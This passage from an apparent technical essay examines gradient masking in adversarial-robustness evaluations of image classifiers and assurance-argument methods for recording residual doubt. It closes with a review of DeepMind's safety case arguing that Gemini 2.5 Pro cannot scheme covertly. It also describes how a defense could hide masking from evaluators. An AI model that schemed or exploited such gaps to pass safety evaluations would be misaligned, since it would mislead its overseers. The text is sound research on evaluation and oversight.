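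Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes across many neighbouring pixels. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even under majority voting, and *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same kind of attack. But the attack uses a perceptual measure to limit how different the image looks, and does not limit the change to each pixel value to 8/255, so it cannot refute a claim stated in terms of ε. For DiffPure with majority voting over ten copies, the relevant result is the 39.45% accuracy that remained under AutoAttack at 8/255 with corrected gradients, which alone would refute a claim of 50%.

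## Why passing every symptom test does not rule out masking

A matched attack such as BPDA or EOT removes the doubt about an obstacle that the evaluator has already found. Developers often want to claim something more general, that nothing at all is misleading the gradients, and many of them argue for it like this:

1. If a model masks its gradients, it shows at least one of the five symptoms.
2. This model shows none of them.
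3. Therefore this model does not mask its gradients.

The argument is valid, and developers can check the second premise by running the tests, but the first premise is doubtful. When Athalye and colleagues published the list, they warned that these behaviours "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Their work supports something closer to the converse, that a model with one of the symptoms probably masks its gradients. Even when they judged that adversarial training does not mask gradients, they first pointed out that their own attacks had succeeded on some images, so they were not relying on the tests alone.

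The argument is nevertheless popular. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list as a checklist. More recently, *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defense passes all the checks, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) relies on three properties drawn from the same guidelines.

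### The premise that the list is complete

The electric light example of Bloomfield and colleagues includes a side-claim that only the bulb, switch and wiring could be at fault. The argument about masking similarly needs a side-claim that every model with masked gradients shows at least one of the five symptoms.

Let M stand for masking and S₁ to S₅ for the symptoms. The findings of Athalye and colleagues support, at least roughly,

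S₁ or S₂ or S₃ or S₄ or S₅ → M

whereas the developers need

M → S₁ or S₂ or S₃ or S₄ or S₅

Inferring "not M" from the first formula and the absence of symptoms is denying the antecedent. The inference is sound only if the second formula also holds.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim for a list of hazards with evidence that engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They add that the argument must consider the hazards in combination as well as individually. The list of symptoms came from observing defenses that failed, not from a systematic analysis of how gradients can mislead an attack. Combinations matter here too, because the best-known counterexample combines random noise with adversarial training.

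### A defense that passed the checklist

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add fresh random noise to a network's weights each time it classifies an image:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here vᵢ is a weight, σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, and α sets the layer's noise level. Training adjusts α along with the weights. Ordinary training pushed α below 0.01 in every layer and left the network with 0% accuracy under PGD. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples that PGD generates. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ResNet-20, a small network, then had 45.94% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.14% after adversarial training without the noise.

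The conference version, *Parametric Noise Injection* (2019), considers whether masking explains this gain and reports that the defense passes all five tests, but these results are weaker evidence against masking than five passes suggest.

| Symptom test | Evidence reported | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | FGSM leaves 54.48% accuracy and PGD 45.94% | Both attacks follow gradients from single random draws |
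| Black-box against white-box | Examples built on another model leave 75.13%; ZOO, a score-based attack, succeeds on 57.72% of 200 images | ZOO's results come without a distortion bound, and the noise disturbs ZOO too |
| No distortion bound | PGD reduces accuracy to 0% as ε grows | A weakened attack can still succeed when it may change the image freely |
| Random sampling | No experiment | The paper argues that the test does not apply |
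| Larger ε | Accuracy falls along the same curve | A weakened attack also does better with more room |

The random sampling test concerns the images that PGD failed to break at the bound in the claim. The argument for dismissing it is that it matters only if PGD finds no adversarial examples, and PGD does find them at larger bounds. But successes at other bounds give no information about the images that PGD failed to break at the claimed one. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* dismisses the test for a similar reason, arguing that FGSM and PGD still fool the model.

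*Parametric Noise Injection* also reports that accuracy levelled off after about 40 PGD steps and was still above that of ordinary adversarial training at 100. The paper argues that if random gradients were protecting the model, enough steps should eventually break it. But more steps need not break it, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient. In the earlier one-pixel example, where 60% of single draws have the wrong sign, 100 steps of PGD would move the pixel the wrong way about 60 times and the right way about 40, so more steps would only push it further in the wrong direction.

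### The result under EOT

Popovic and colleagues used EOT, which averages the gradient before taking the sign, to attack the same defense on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 of the 1,000 classes and fine-tuned a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and five random restarts. EOT averaged 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table gives their results for weight noise with one noise level per layer.

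| Model | ε | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 2/255 | 72.24% | 65.44% | – |
| ResNet-50, noise | 2/255 | 77.60% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, no noise | 4/255 | 61.72% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50, noise | 4/255 | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 2/255 | 53.27% | 42.33% | – |
| DeiT-S, noise | 2/255 | 58.06% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 4/255 | 39.98% | 27.24% | – |
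| DeiT-S, noise | 4/255 | 47.12% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Popovic and colleagues tried 16 noisy configurations, including some with noise in the network's activations instead of its weights. In every one, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD, but adding EOT to the attack brought accuracy below that of the noise-free model. For ResNet-50 at 2/255, an apparent gain of 4.82 percentage points became a loss of 2.74.

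The FGSM results suggest why the comparison with PGD had not revealed the masking. Against the same ResNet-50 at 2/255, adding EOT lowered accuracy by 6.3 points under FGSM, from 77.60% to 71.30%, and by 7.56 points under PGD. The noise had weakened both attacks by similar amounts, so PGD still did better than FGSM. The symptom appears only when masking weakens the iterative attack so much more than the single-step attack that their order reverses.

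This is masking in Gomes's sense, which is a matter of degree. Even mild masking can make a claim false. The developers in the running example measured 55% accuracy under PGD and claimed 50% robust accuracy. If PGD had missed as large a share of images as it did here, robust accuracy would be at most 47.4%, and their claim would be false.

### The argument before and after

Before the EOT result, the case for the noise on ResNet-50 at 2/255 would have looked like this:

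- **Claim:** The noise raises robust accuracy.
  - **Evidence:** PGD left 70.26% of images correctly classified with the noise and 65.44% without it.
  - **Inference rule:** If PGD breaks fewer images, fewer images have adversarial examples.
    - **Undercutting:** Unless the noisy model masks its gradients. (Removed: none of the five symptoms appeared.)
      - **Side-claim:** Every model that masks its gradients shows at least one symptom. (Assumed.)

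Afterwards it looks like this:

- **Claim:** The noise raises robust accuracy. (Unsupported.)
  - **Evidence:** PGD with EOT left 62.70% with the noise, and PGD left 65.44% without it.
  - **Inference rule:** If PGD breaks fewer images, fewer images have adversarial examples.
    - **Undercutting:** Unless the noisy model masks its gradients. (Confirmed for PGD without EOT.)
      - **Side-claim:** Every model that masks its gradients shows at least one symptom. (False, if the noisy model passes all five tests.)

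Popovic and colleagues conclude that the noise produced its apparent gain in robustness mainly by obfuscating gradients. Their results refute the gain that PGD had measured, but do not prove that the noise makes the network less robust. Both 62.70% and 65.44% are upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the noise-free model's figure further.

A false side-claim also affects arguments about other models. Any developer who used the same checklist to remove the masking defeater relied on the same premise, so that defeater is open again. Their models may well have useful gradients, but passing the checklist no longer establishes this.

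### Limits of the counterexample

The five passed symptom tests and the EOT result come from different models. Rakin and colleagues tested small residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255. Popovic and colleagues tested larger networks on ImageNet with bounds of 2/255 and 4/255. In their tables, PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM in every configuration, so their models also passed that test, but they do not report the other four. A strict counterexample would be a single trained model that passes all five tests but loses accuracy under EOT.

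A more careful checklist might also have caught the problem. Nobody ran the random sampling test, and a black-box attack at the same bound as PGD might have found adversarial examples that PGD missed. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the checklist as developers use it than against the best version of it. Even so, the developers' argument depends on the side-claim, and doubts about the counterexample are not evidence for it.

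The noisy ResNet-50 also withstood PGD with EOT on 62.70% of images at 2/255, presumably in large part because of the adversarial training.

An earlier clue fell outside the checklist. When Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in their trained ResNet-20, accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.94% to 31.45%, well below the 39.14% of the network trained without noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* considers whether the randomness was merely weakening the attack, but rejects this explanation, partly because the network had passed the checklist. The drop was a good reason to try EOT, although it doesn't settle the question, since weights trained to work with noise may do worse without it for other reasons.

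### When the comparison attack is weak

The black-box test is reliable only if the black-box attack is strong. If that attack finds almost no adversarial examples, a white-box attack will look stronger even when masking has severely weakened it.

In *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector built from a spiking neural network, white-box attacks did serious damage, while adversarial examples transferred from other models had almost no effect. The paper calls this inconsistent with obfuscated gradients, and also cites a steady trend in the results from 10-step PGD to a stronger 100-step attack. But it tested no black-box attacks other than transfer attacks, and it leaves query-based attacks to future work. The comparison therefore shows only that the white-box attacks beat very weak black-box attacks, and a query-based attack would have been a harder test.

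Some defenses weaken the comparison attack deliberately. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe a wrapper that alters the class probabilities a model returns but keeps its top label. A score-based attacker tries to reduce f, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The wrapper returns probabilities with a different gap, f̃, chosen so that its gradient points away from the true one as far as possible:

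minimise ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩ subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

The true probabilities are ŷ, the returned ones are ỹ, and ξ, set to 0.5 in the experiments, limits the total change. An attacker who follows the returned scores goes in the wrong direction. Javeri and colleagues prove that when an attack tries very small random steps and keeps those that seem to help, its chance of misjudging a step is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°. At 50°, a typical angle in their ImageNet measurements, the attack misjudges at least 28% of its steps.

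On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image, the wrapper reduced the success rate of the Square attack, a random search, from 87.76% to 4.15% when the bound was on total (Euclidean) distance. With a bound of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value, the rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71%.

The wrapper does not change the model's robust accuracy, because the top label is always the same with and without it. Every adversarial example for the bare model therefore also fools the wrapped one. In the per-pixel experiment, fewer than 1% of images were still classified correctly after the attack on the bare model, but about 69% were after the same attack on the wrapped model.

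Such a wrapper could hide the black-box symptom. Suppose masked gradients limit PGD to breaking 45% of a model's images, while the Square attack breaks 70%. An evaluator would notice the reversed order. With the wrapper, the Square attack might break only 20%, and the order would look normal although no image was safer. This is an inference from the results of Javeri and colleagues, who built the wrapper to slow down outside attackers, not to influence evaluations. To avoid the problem, an evaluator with full access has to know about the wrapper, and can then attack the bare model's scores or use a decision-based attack, which relies only on the labels that the wrapper leaves unchanged.

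### What a clean result is worth

A clean checklist is still evidence, and the ratio in Good's measure gives its strength:

P(clean | unmasked) / P(clean | masked)

Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that 95% of unmasked models pass all five tests, with the rest failing because of chance or poor settings, and that 30% of masked models also pass. Passing all five then multiplies the odds against masking by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. An evaluator who initially put the chance of masking at 50% would lower it to 24%. One who started at seven in nine, the share of defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients, would lower it only to about 52%.

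Finding a symptom is much stronger evidence for masking than passing all five tests is against it. With the same values, 70% of masked models and 5% of unmasked ones show at least one symptom, so finding one multiplies the odds of masking by 14.

The most important number is the 30%, the share of masked models that pass every test. If the list of symptoms were complete, this share would be zero, and a single clean result would rule out masking. At 5% the likelihood ratio would be 19, and at 60% it would be only 1.6. To bring a 50% chance of masking down to 1%, the ratio would have to be 99, so fewer than one masked model in 100 could pass.

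There is little data for estimating this number. Talluri's detection rate covers a different set of signals. Known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers are most likely to have noticed masking when its symptoms were obvious.

The five tests should not be treated as independent pieces of evidence. Suppose 99% of unmasked models and 50% of masked ones pass each test. If the results were independent, an unmasked model would be about 30 times as likely as a masked one to pass all five. If the same half of the masked models passed every test, it would be only about twice as likely, which is no better than for a single test. The checklist for *Parametric Noise Injection* was closer to the second case, since three of its five passes relied on the same graph of accuracy against ε.

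Bayes' theorem is behind the advice of Bloomfield and Rushby to look for surprising further evidence. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence already in hand and E₂ the new evidence, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

For a randomised model, PGD with EOT could easily break many more images. If it doesn't, that result is surprising given E₁ alone, and it is more informative than the result of another attack that follows single noisy gradients.

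### Adding EOT to the list

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, and an evaluator should do so for a randomised model. But they say that the longer list may still not cover every case.

The result of the extra test depends heavily on how the evaluator runs it. In all six DeiT-S configurations, the noisy model still looked better than the noise-free one under FGSM with EOT, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The apparent benefit disappeared only when Popovic and colleagues combined EOT with PGD. An evaluator who added EOT only to the one-step attack would have done the extra test and still missed the problem.

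EOT also doesn't help when masking has a cause other than randomness. If a model rounds its input, every draw gives a zero gradient, so the average is zero too. Javeri and colleagues similarly argue that their wrapper gives a consistently misleading answer, which averaging cannot correct. When they added EOT with ten repetitions to the Square attack, it succeeded on 24.04% of ImageNet images against a wrapped transformer. Another adaptive attack, which looks for patterns in the defense's responses, reached 30.12%. Tramèr and colleagues broke a noise-based detector whose designers had already used EOT, but with the wrong loss.

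*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense based on filtered transformations of the image, extends the list further. It uses BPDA and EOT and adds two checks on the gradients. The first measures their size. The median was 1.67, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72, so the gradients were neither vanishing nor exploding. The second compares the slope that the gradient predicts in ten random directions with the change in loss after a small movement of the image. The differences were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and *DRIFT* concludes that the gradients are informative and unmasked.

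These checks are good evidence that the software computes the derivative correctly, but they do not show that following the derivative leads to an adversarial example. In the two-pixel rounding example, the computed gradient and the measured slope over a change of 0.01 are both zero, so they agree, yet PGD makes no progress. *DRIFT*'s check on gradient size would catch that case, but not a loss surface with a low peak near the image, where PGD can get stuck even though the gradient is accurate and of normal size along the way.

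PGD can fail for reasons that even a complete list of masking symptoms would not cover. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies another cause of overestimated robustness, which it distinguishes from obfuscated gradients. A developer who had ruled out every form of masking would still need a separate defeater for imbalanced gradients.

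## Recording the doubt that remains

A developer can add imbalanced gradients to the list of defeaters, and add other causes of failure as researchers discover them, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Some doubt therefore remains after the experiments, and the developer has to record it in the assurance argument so that other people can judge it.

Suppose the classifier's developers have checked all eight warning signs in the earlier table. The five symptom tests found no problem. The attacks matched to non-differentiable steps, random choices and long computations broke no further images, and the developers have evidence that each attack was working. They then add a ninth defeater: "Unless PGD fails on this classifier for a reason that is not on the list." This is a completeness defeater, and they know of no experiment that would remove it.

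### The Baconian count

The simplest way to record the remaining doubt is to count defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. They read it as "i out of n" and say that it is not a fraction.

Their keypad example shows what to count. Besides the design review described earlier, the claim about the key markings rests on logs that show no user errors, and six specific doubts apply:

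| Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers examined an outdated design | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
| User logs | The users were not typical | Open |
| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Open |

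Confidence in the claim is therefore 4|6. The full diagram contains eight defeaters, but Goodenough and colleagues count only those at or nearest the ends of the branches, which excludes two general doubts that the six specific ones replace.

The same method gives 8|9 for the developers' list. Without the completeness defeater it would give 8|8, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, meaning only that no identified doubt remains. A developer who identified only one doubt and removed it would have 1|1. The designers of the noise defense discussed earlier, who reported that it passed all five symptom tests, could have written 5|5 before anyone tried EOT.

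The keypad argument has its own completeness defeater, one level higher. It attacks the rule that entry errors are under control once designers have dealt with every identified design error. The objection is that designers may have overlooked one. The two rules underneath the claim about markings have no such defeater. Adding one to each would change 4|6 to 4|8, even though the review and logs would be the same.

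### Merging and splitting defeaters

The count also depends on how finely the developers divide their doubts. All five symptom tests check for signs that PGD is missing adversarial examples, so a developer could reasonably record them as one defeater, "Unless a symptom test shows a problem," which would leave five entries and a count of 4|5. Another developer might instead replace each of the three attack classes with the four conditions for trusting a matched attack, which would give 18 entries and a count of 17|18.

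The experiments and their results are the same in all three cases, but reading the counts as fractions gives 80%, 89% and 94%. Goodenough and colleagues rule out that reading, but the notation makes it an easy mistake, and they offer no other way to compare two counts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that confidence is supposed to rise with each resolved defeater, but by an undefined amount. Averaging over random draws may be the most important test for a randomised classifier and is pointless for one that makes no random choices, yet it adds one to the count in both cases.

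Goodenough and colleagues reply that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that they mainly want to know how many defeaters remain, so that people can decide whether those doubts deserve more work. By that measure, the three counts agree, since the same single defeater remains in each.

The reply works for defeaters that the developers have eliminated, but the developers can also split the open defeater. PGD might fail because of an unlisted form of masking, because of something other than masking, or because two listed causes combine in a way that no single test exposes. Listing these doubts separately changes 8|9 to 8|11, leaving three open defeaters instead of one, although nobody has learned anything new about the classifier. Readers therefore learn more from the wording of an open defeater than from the number of open defeaters.

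### Accepting a residual risk

Under Assurance 2.0, the developers would support the claim that PGD is a reliable search on this classifier with eight subclaims, one for each possible obstacle, and a side-claim that there are no other obstacles. The ninth defeater, the completeness defeater, is a doubt about this side-claim. Until somebody investigates it, the side-claim and the 50% claim stay unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues call such an argument "open".

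The developers can close the defeater without another experiment by accepting it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues define a residual risk as a defeater that has no supporting argument of its own and has been specially designated and justified. Their rules then treat it as false, so it no longer affects the side-claim.

| What has happened to the completeness defeater | Its value | The 50% claim |
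|---|---|---|
| Nobody has investigated it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An investigation confirmed it | True | Unsupported |
| An investigation refuted it | False | True |
| The developers accepted it as a residual risk | False | True |

The last two rows have the same logical values, although somebody showed that the doubt was mistaken in one case and accepted it in the other. Readers can tell which happened only from the written justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues require to explain why the risk is tolerable, considering both its likelihood and its impact.

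Developers could get the same result by stating an assumption, "The eight obstacles are the only ones," which the rules treat as true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand two faults. Its developers can assume that no more than two will occur, or they can record as a defeater that the argument ignores a third. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater as a more open way to acknowledge the concern.

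*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a stricter scheme that rates every claim and defeater as true, false or uncertain. A single uncertain defeater can make the main claim uncertain. The paper's example is a machine learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. In tests, it found as many cracks as human experts did in the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure itself, and this unresolved doubt leaves the claim about the tool uncertain.

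Hafver and colleagues argue that nobody should accept an argument with an uncertainty left in it. They allow an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can reliably detect when it fails and respond. The classifier's developers cannot stop others from inventing attacks, so they would have to rely on detection.

### A bound on the remaining doubt

Once the developers have accepted a residual risk, Assurance 2.0 ignores it when judging whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby justify this on the ground that the accepted risks are insignificant, and they derive a bound that shows which doubts to check. An argument is deductive if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the truth of the claim above them. Let C be the main claim and D the event that the argument is deductive. Slightly condensed, the derivation begins

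P(¬C) = P(¬C and D) + P(¬C and ¬D) ≤ P(¬C and D) + P(¬D)

Software can check that the parts of the argument fit together, so Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the developers have already rejected any argument that fails this check. If the argument is deductive and each of its steps is correct, C is true. C can therefore be false while D holds only if some step is wrong. That step either brings in evidence or reasons from one claim to another (an "interior" step), which gives

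P(¬C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Doubts connected with gradient masking can fall into any of the three classes:

| Class | What may be wrong | Example for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The subclaims leave out a case | PGD fails for a reason that is not among the eight |
| Evidential | The evidence is not what it seems | The attack code contains a bug |
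| Interior | A reasoning step does not hold here | EOT averaged too few draws, so its failure does not clear the random component |

Evidential doubts that are small for each item can still matter, because the same problem may affect many items. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording such systematic concerns separately, since they are otherwise lost among the assessments of individual pieces of evidence. If the developers took all their attacks from one software library, a single bug in it could weaken most of the eight eliminations.

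Bloomfield and Rushby limit which interior doubts developers may accept. If the written justification for a step is merely unconvincing, the doubt may sometimes remain. If somebody suspects that the step is wrong, the developers must investigate and eliminate the doubt. For example, if FGSM breaks images that PGD missed, the developers have a specific reason to think that PGD's failure to break an image does not show robustness, and they may not accept that doubt as a residual risk.

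The completeness defeater is close to this limit. "The list may omit a cause" is a deductiveness doubt, which is allowed to remain. "PGD's failure may not mean that these images are robust" is much the same worry, but worded as a suspicion that an interior step is wrong. An assessor should therefore ask what prompted the doubt. If it was an odd result, the developers have more work to do, however they classify the doubt.

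The bound is cautious in one way, because it treats every justified doubt as making C false. Even if some unlisted cause misled PGD, at least half the images might still be robust. But the bound holds only if the developers have identified all the residual doubts. If they leave out the completeness defeater, the right-hand side shrinks and may no longer be a bound.

### Three levels of risk

Exact probabilities are often unavailable, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors need to know only whether each risk is well below an acceptable threshold. By risk they mean the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost. They sort residual doubts into three levels:

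- **Significant:** the doubt exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developers must eliminate it or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- **Negligible:** all the doubts of this kind together are below the threshold.

A finished argument may contain negligible doubts, and minor ones if the developers keep their number and combined severity under control.

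One minor doubt about the classifier is that PGD may have missed an adversarial example for a particular image through bad luck. The developers' margin of 50 images can absorb ten such misses but not a hundred. The completeness defeater is different because an unlisted form of masking could use up the whole margin at once. Its level depends on how likely that is and how much harm would follow.

Estimates of likelihood need care when there is an attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a self-driving car whose vision system misreads an isolated video frame, which has no consequences if the car reads the frames before and after correctly. An attacker who can alter one frame may be able to alter the next hundred, so the rarity of errors in ordinary driving gives little reassurance about errors an attacker causes.

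For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave experts to judge both the risks and the threshold. They want the assessor to finish with a "sentencing statement", declaring that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the argument is insufficient to decide. The assessor then gives reasons under headings such as the context of the decision, the reasoning from evidence to claim, the doubts explored, and possible biases and fallacies.

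Under one heading, the assessor records what evidence could disprove the judgement. For the classifier, this could be adversarial examples within 8/255 for 51 of the 550 images. Under the heading for doubts, the assessor would name the completeness defeater and say whether the developers' reasons for accepting it are good enough. A later reader can then use both entries to tell whether a new attack should change the verdict.

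### A card for the completeness defeater

A sentencing statement covers the whole argument, while a Defeater Card describes one doubt. The template by Gohar and colleagues includes what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers are dealing with it. The doubt's status may be open, mitigated or residual. The rationale field gives the reasons for the doubt or, if the developers dismiss it, their reasons for doing so. Other fields record the risk that remains after mitigation and the events that should prompt a new assessment.

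The developers could fill in a card for the ninth defeater like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | Defeater 9, version 1.0, open |
| Affected part of the argument | The side-claim that the eight listed defeaters cover every way PGD can fail on this classifier |
| Description | Unless PGD misses adversarial examples within 8/255 for a reason outside the list |
| Source | Review of published attacks, including EOT against a noise-based defense and work on imbalanced gradients |
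| Rationale | The list comes from defenses that researchers have already broken, and no systematic analysis shows that it is complete |
| Underlying assumption | The eight earlier results still hold for this version of the model |
| Severity | High if true, since most of the 550 images could be affected; likelihood not yet assessed |
| Contributors | One specialist in adversarial attacks and one assurance engineer |
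| When it arises | Whenever an attacker uses a method that does not share PGD's weakness |
| Where it applies | White-box attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 |
| Monitoring and mitigation | Run a decision-based attack and a test with planted adversarial examples; review new attacks every three months |
| Reliability of the mitigation | A decision-based attack needs no gradients, but may run out of queries |
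| Limitations | No experiment covers attacks that nobody has invented |
| Residual risk | An attacker with a better method breaks many of the images that PGD missed |
| Reassess when | The developers retrain the model, change ε or replace the attack software, or a new attack breaks a similar model |

A completeness defeater can easily become too vague to be useful. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They also cite Rushby's view that a challenge without a defined scope cannot be falsified. This card at least names the search, the classifier and the bound, and its source field lists published cases where similar lists proved incomplete.

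Their example concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining sensors made detection more reliable. According to the rationale field, combining badly calibrated sensors can instead amplify their errors. The card also records that the proposed fix is unavailable on some airframes, and that the drone may still miss an aircraft. A diagram showing only the defeater with a tick beside it would have left out these details.

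Gohar and colleagues warn that cards do not prevent "defeater hacking", in which developers omit, misclassify or select defeaters to make an argument look stronger. For example, a developer could split an easy symptom test into ten defeaters and remove them all. Cards make this easier to notice, since all ten would have nearly the same rationale, but a reviewer still has to read them. Gohar and colleagues present two case studies and leave user studies to future work, so how much the cards help in practice is uncertain.

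### When confidence becomes a single number

A manager who has to approve the classifier may prefer a percentage to a written record of the remaining doubt. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating one. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then varied it to see whether the results still made sense. For nine methods, they found a case with an implausible result. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for variation.

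One counterexample is an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. The method splits belief in the main claim into three parts and accepts the argument if the part for "sufficient" is larger than the part for "uncertain".

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
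| The same, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row, good evidence about 20 hazards almost hides the bad evidence about the remaining one. Eight successful eliminations could hide an open completeness defeater in the same way. In the third row, merging hazards reverses the verdict, although the system and the evidence are unchanged. This method has the same counting problem as a Baconian count, although it looks far more precise.

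Another counterexample directly concerns completeness. The original example started with 85% confidence that the engineers had identified every hazard and arrived at 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the first figure to 99.9%, the second rose to 90.0%, and when they lowered the first to 0.1%, the second fell only to 86.4%. The method is therefore useless for judging the ninth defeater, since it would still give 86% confidence in the system to someone almost certain that the list of hazards was incomplete.

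Two other methods failed in ways that an evaluator of attacks should recognise. One relied on a questionnaire with a question about whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. The answer could be an emphatic yes even if the information showed that they were incompetent. A form that records whether the evaluators used EOT has the same weakness. The other method considered the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it gave two systems the same rating even though the most severe failure was a million times as frequent in one as in the other.

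Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on such a method to approve a critical system without strong evidence that the method's results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that all twelve methods can give implausible results, which is more than Graydon and Holloway showed. They suspect that the methods fail because they combine two jobs, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring how much confidence it deserves. They would first judge soundness as a matter of logic, then calculate a probability only for arguments that pass. This order would deal with two of the counterexamples. If the evidence for a hazard were very poor, or the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete, a claim in the argument would be unsupported and no probability would be calculated. Bloomfield and Rushby say they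 have yet to confirm that their approach removes the problems.

Using probabilities instead of a Baconian count does not obviously remove the problem of merging. To combine confidence in several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest either multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, or adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1. If the developers are 99% confident in each of their eight eliminations, both methods give about 92%. If they merge the five symptom tests into one subclaim and are 99% confident in that, both give about 96%. Dividing the list more finely therefore lowers confidence, whereas it raised the Baconian count when read as a fraction.

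Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the absolute numbers may have little direct value. In their calculation, 99% confidence at the bottom of an argument shrinks to 7% after four levels of steps, each with three subclaims and a side-claim. They respond that confidence in several small steps is often greater than in one large step. They use the numbers mainly to compare parts of an argument or to explore the effect of a doubt.

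Assurance 2.0 also leaves residual doubts out of the calculation behind the 92%, so the figure doesn't change if the developers accept the completeness defeater. They can lower the figure by hand to see what difference the doubt might make. Otherwise, anyone who quotes the percentage has to mention the accepted risk separately.

Developers who include the side-claim about completeness need very high confidence in every claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to part of an argument that an AI system could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. With nine components, including the claim that the list is complete, adding up the doubts would require about 99.4% in each.

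Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, but found that trying to estimate them improved the argument. They also suggest prioritizing defeaters by their possible effect on overall confidence and on logical soundness, how likely they are to be true, and how much effort they would take to resolve. A Baconian count includes none of these factors. The completeness defeater would rank high for its possible effects, but the developers could hardly estimate the effort needed to resolve it, since they do not know what they would be looking for.

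### Residual doubt in a published safety case

In a published safety case (an assurance argument about safety), Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Like the robustness argument, this one relied heavily on failures, in this case the model's poor results on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation.

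Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to assess the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They recommend that reviewers of a safety-critical system check that the argument is complete and that every remaining defeater is a residual doubt whose risk someone has assessed, communicated and accepted. To reduce bias, reviewers may want to estimate that risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate.

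DeepMind listed several defeaters itself and maintained that its argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable. But DeepMind had neither quantified those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and the reviewers concluded that nobody could accept them on that basis. By this standard, writing "one completeness defeater open" beside the 50% claim would be honest but not enough. The developers would also have to assess the risk and say who had accepted it.

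The reviewers did not calculate confidence in DeepMind's main claim because the argument was not yet logically sound. Two of them weighed the test results using confirmation theory, the approach behind Good's measure. They found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful, and the review gives its judgements in words such as "weak confirmation". One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped to design Assurance 2.0, so the review shows how the method works when experienced people use it, but is not an independent test.

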